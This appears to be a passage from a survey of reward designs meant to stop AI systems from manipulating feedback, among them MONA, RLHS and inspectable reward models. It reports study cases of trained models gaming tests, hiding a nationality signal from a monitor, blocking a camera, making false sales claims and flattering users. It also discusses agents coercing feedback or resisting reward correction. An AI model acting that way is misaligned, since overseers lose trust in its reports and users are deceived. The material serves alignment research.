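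The assistant has no reason to change the household's tastes or to protect them. It would order from a salty restaurant that was best on other grounds, even though their tastes might change as a result. Under this objective, as under the natural-shifts reward, an assistant could still push Derek into poetry. The designers also have to choose the delicate state and the default action, and the causal model has to be right. Reviewers could help by checking the change in taste that the model predicts, without being exposed to its cause.

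### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Influence often takes more than one step. The dinner assistant could suggest a long swim in the afternoon so that everybody is starving by the evening and accepts whatever it proposes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the suggestion credit for the acceptance that follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its objective differs from the usual one as follows:

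$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t$$

The term $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for an action, and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer gives this approval before seeing what follows. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. In the swim example, the reward would depend on what the household thought of the swim that afternoon.

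Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three tasks, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary training. Language models did the two office tasks, which had two steps each, and a simple agent did the box task.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass | Lower measured score, but better code according to hidden tests |
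| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Rewrites that hinted at nationality through their tone | No use of nationality, and about the best score possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the loan data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then rejected the English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. But the monitor may not have caused the model to hide nationality's role. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left them out and used hints.

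The approval doesn't have to be very accurate. In the box task, the agent still did well with quite noisy approval if it could look a suitable number of steps ahead. But approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen model that read the rewritten application, the agent learned to steer that model through the application's tone. A prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might spot the hints and correctly forecast a high reward.

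MONA rules out good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They wrote in January 2025 that systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

They also prove, using a causal diagram, that the system has no incentive to control later states or rewards but still has an incentive to control its present approval. A chat assistant can therefore still gain by flattering the user in a single reply. Asking the system to justify its action may help the overseer, but it also gives the system more opportunity to persuade. Developers need steps that are small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to cause serious harm. If they choose between trained systems by keeping whichever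 one earns the most over a year, they could also bring back the long-term incentive that Krueger and colleagues found.

### Judging after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and shows evaluators the simulated consequences of advice before they rate it. Someone who rates shopping advice straight after a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser can make that guess too optimistic. In *RLHS*, a language model simulates what the user would buy and whether the product would meet the user's needs. If the adviser falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television still lacks it.

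The researchers trained one model on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after simulated outcomes, with a larger language model simulating the shoppers. They then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two models. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met it.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
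|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

An unsuitable purchase scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable option. Shoppers were about equally happy with both models at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

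The study is strong evidence about false claims, but it can't show how well the method works when people's values change, because the researchers gave each participant a fixed requirement. Judging afterwards wouldn't protect Bob, who approves of the conspiracy content once his values have changed. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages.

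Farquhar and colleagues object that judging by outcomes gives a system a reason to arrange those outcomes over several steps. They would rather keep judging by foresight and deal with flattery by other means. Both sides have evidence, and the difference seems to depend on what the system can affect. An adviser can't change a television's resolution by describing it, whereas the rewritten loan application shaped the lending decision. Judging afterwards therefore looks safest when the outcome is a fact outside the system's control and the simulation predicts it accurately.

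### Reward models that people can inspect

Even with careful collection, feedback may contain a preference for flattery that developers don't notice. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, make such preferences visible. They turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each answer on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum:

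$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

Here $s_i$ is the answer's score on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is that criterion's weight. The researchers estimated the weights from rankings of answers by three open models that followed the constitution. They used 89 criteria, leaving out most of those whose scores hardly varied in their tests.

For one of the models, Gemma, the weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages it. This would have been hidden in a conventional reward model, but here the researchers could see the weight and make it negative. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text after a user claimed to like or dislike it. The stronger the penalty, the less the user's opinion affected the rating, even for a type of text that the models hadn't been trained on. Some effect remained, partly because the scoring was imprecise. Developers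 can also fix the sign of each weight in advance, so that a discouraged trait never gets a positive weight.

A reward model with fixed criteria may also fail to learn some biases. When Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to the labels for job recommendations, conventional reward models passed the bias on, while the models with fixed criteria passed on very little. The criterion for discrimination measures whether an answer treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so the model can't use it to favor the stereotype.

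The adjustments left general test scores broadly stable, though some trained models scored below the originals. The adjustments also couldn't remove real conflicts between goals. A higher weight on helpfulness produced more helpful answers and more harmful ones.

An inspectable reward model protects only against the kinds of influence its criteria list. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, filtering out lies led the assistant to talk people out of their trips, and criteria that covered only lies would miss this too. Gaebler and colleagues trained their models on the best of a fixed set of answers. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which could search much harder for behaviour that the criteria miss.

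### Letting users keep adjusting the reward

Some researchers want feedback to keep changing a system's reward while it acts. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, sketch such a design in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If someone asked for help with fitness, the agent's reward might depend on the person's heart rate, sleep and steps. A neural network would select and combine the measurements, and the user's satisfaction would be used to keep adjusting the network. Silver has said that an agent making too many paperclips could then detect people's distress and change its behavior, but that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

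Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable agent could score higher by forcing people to give good feedback, changing them so that they show less distress, or attaching a step counter to a paint shaker. In his view, using feedback to choose among a hundred measurements doesn't help if every combination would lead a capable agent to do something dangerous. He accepts that developers can correct today's systems by switching them off and changing the reward, but expects this to fail once an agent can plan around it.

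Byrnes gives examples for his claim about every combination but doesn't prove it. Even if he is wrong about some combinations, the sketch leaves open how the agent should treat future changes to its reward. If the agent plans for the reward it will have after those changes, its learning is riggable, and if it maximises only its present reward function, it may resist or ignore corrections. Silver and Sutton add in a footnote that one could treat human feedback as the agent's overall objective, which would reward influence directly.

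A shorter planning horizon would reduce the danger, but it would also give up much of what Silver and Sutton want. They hope for strategies that people wouldn't have found, while MONA deliberately limits systems to strategies that people can evaluate. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and thinks powerful AI will probably need long-term goals. He also thinks nobody, including himself, yet has a reward function that would make such an agent safe.

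### Comparing the designs

Developers can combine many of these designs, since they close different routes to influence.

| Design | Most useful for | What it assumes | How influence can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from records first | Giving a system some knowledge of values before it meets anyone | The records are good enough, and the system doesn't act too early | Live feedback can reward influence later |
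| Frozen reward model | Keeping people's judgements out of reach during a round | Selection and retraining don't favour policies that changed people | Flattery that the model already rewards, and gradual change across rounds |
| Decoupled approval | Feedback that the system can distort while it acts | Any distortion affects all ratings equally, and people can judge actions not taken | Changing what people like |
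| Hypothetical behaviour (ReQueST) | Finding dangerous behaviour before the system acts | The system can imagine its surroundings accurately | Clips that accidentally sway the person |
| Path-specific objectives | Protecting a known state, such as a person's tastes | A correct causal model and a sensible default action | Side effects, and influence along paths that the designers left in |
| MONA | Plans that take several steps to pay off | People can judge each step in advance | Flattery or persuasion within one step |
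| Feedback after outcomes (RLHS) | False or overoptimistic advice | The simulation is accurate, and the system can't affect its results | Changed values, and outcomes that the system arranges |
| Inspectable reward model | Finding and correcting a known bias in feedback | The criteria cover what matters, and the scores are accurate | Any kind of influence missing from the list |
| Reward that users keep adjusting | Goals that differ between people and change over time | People notice problems, and the system doesn't interfere with their feedback | Making people easier to satisfy, or forcing their approval |
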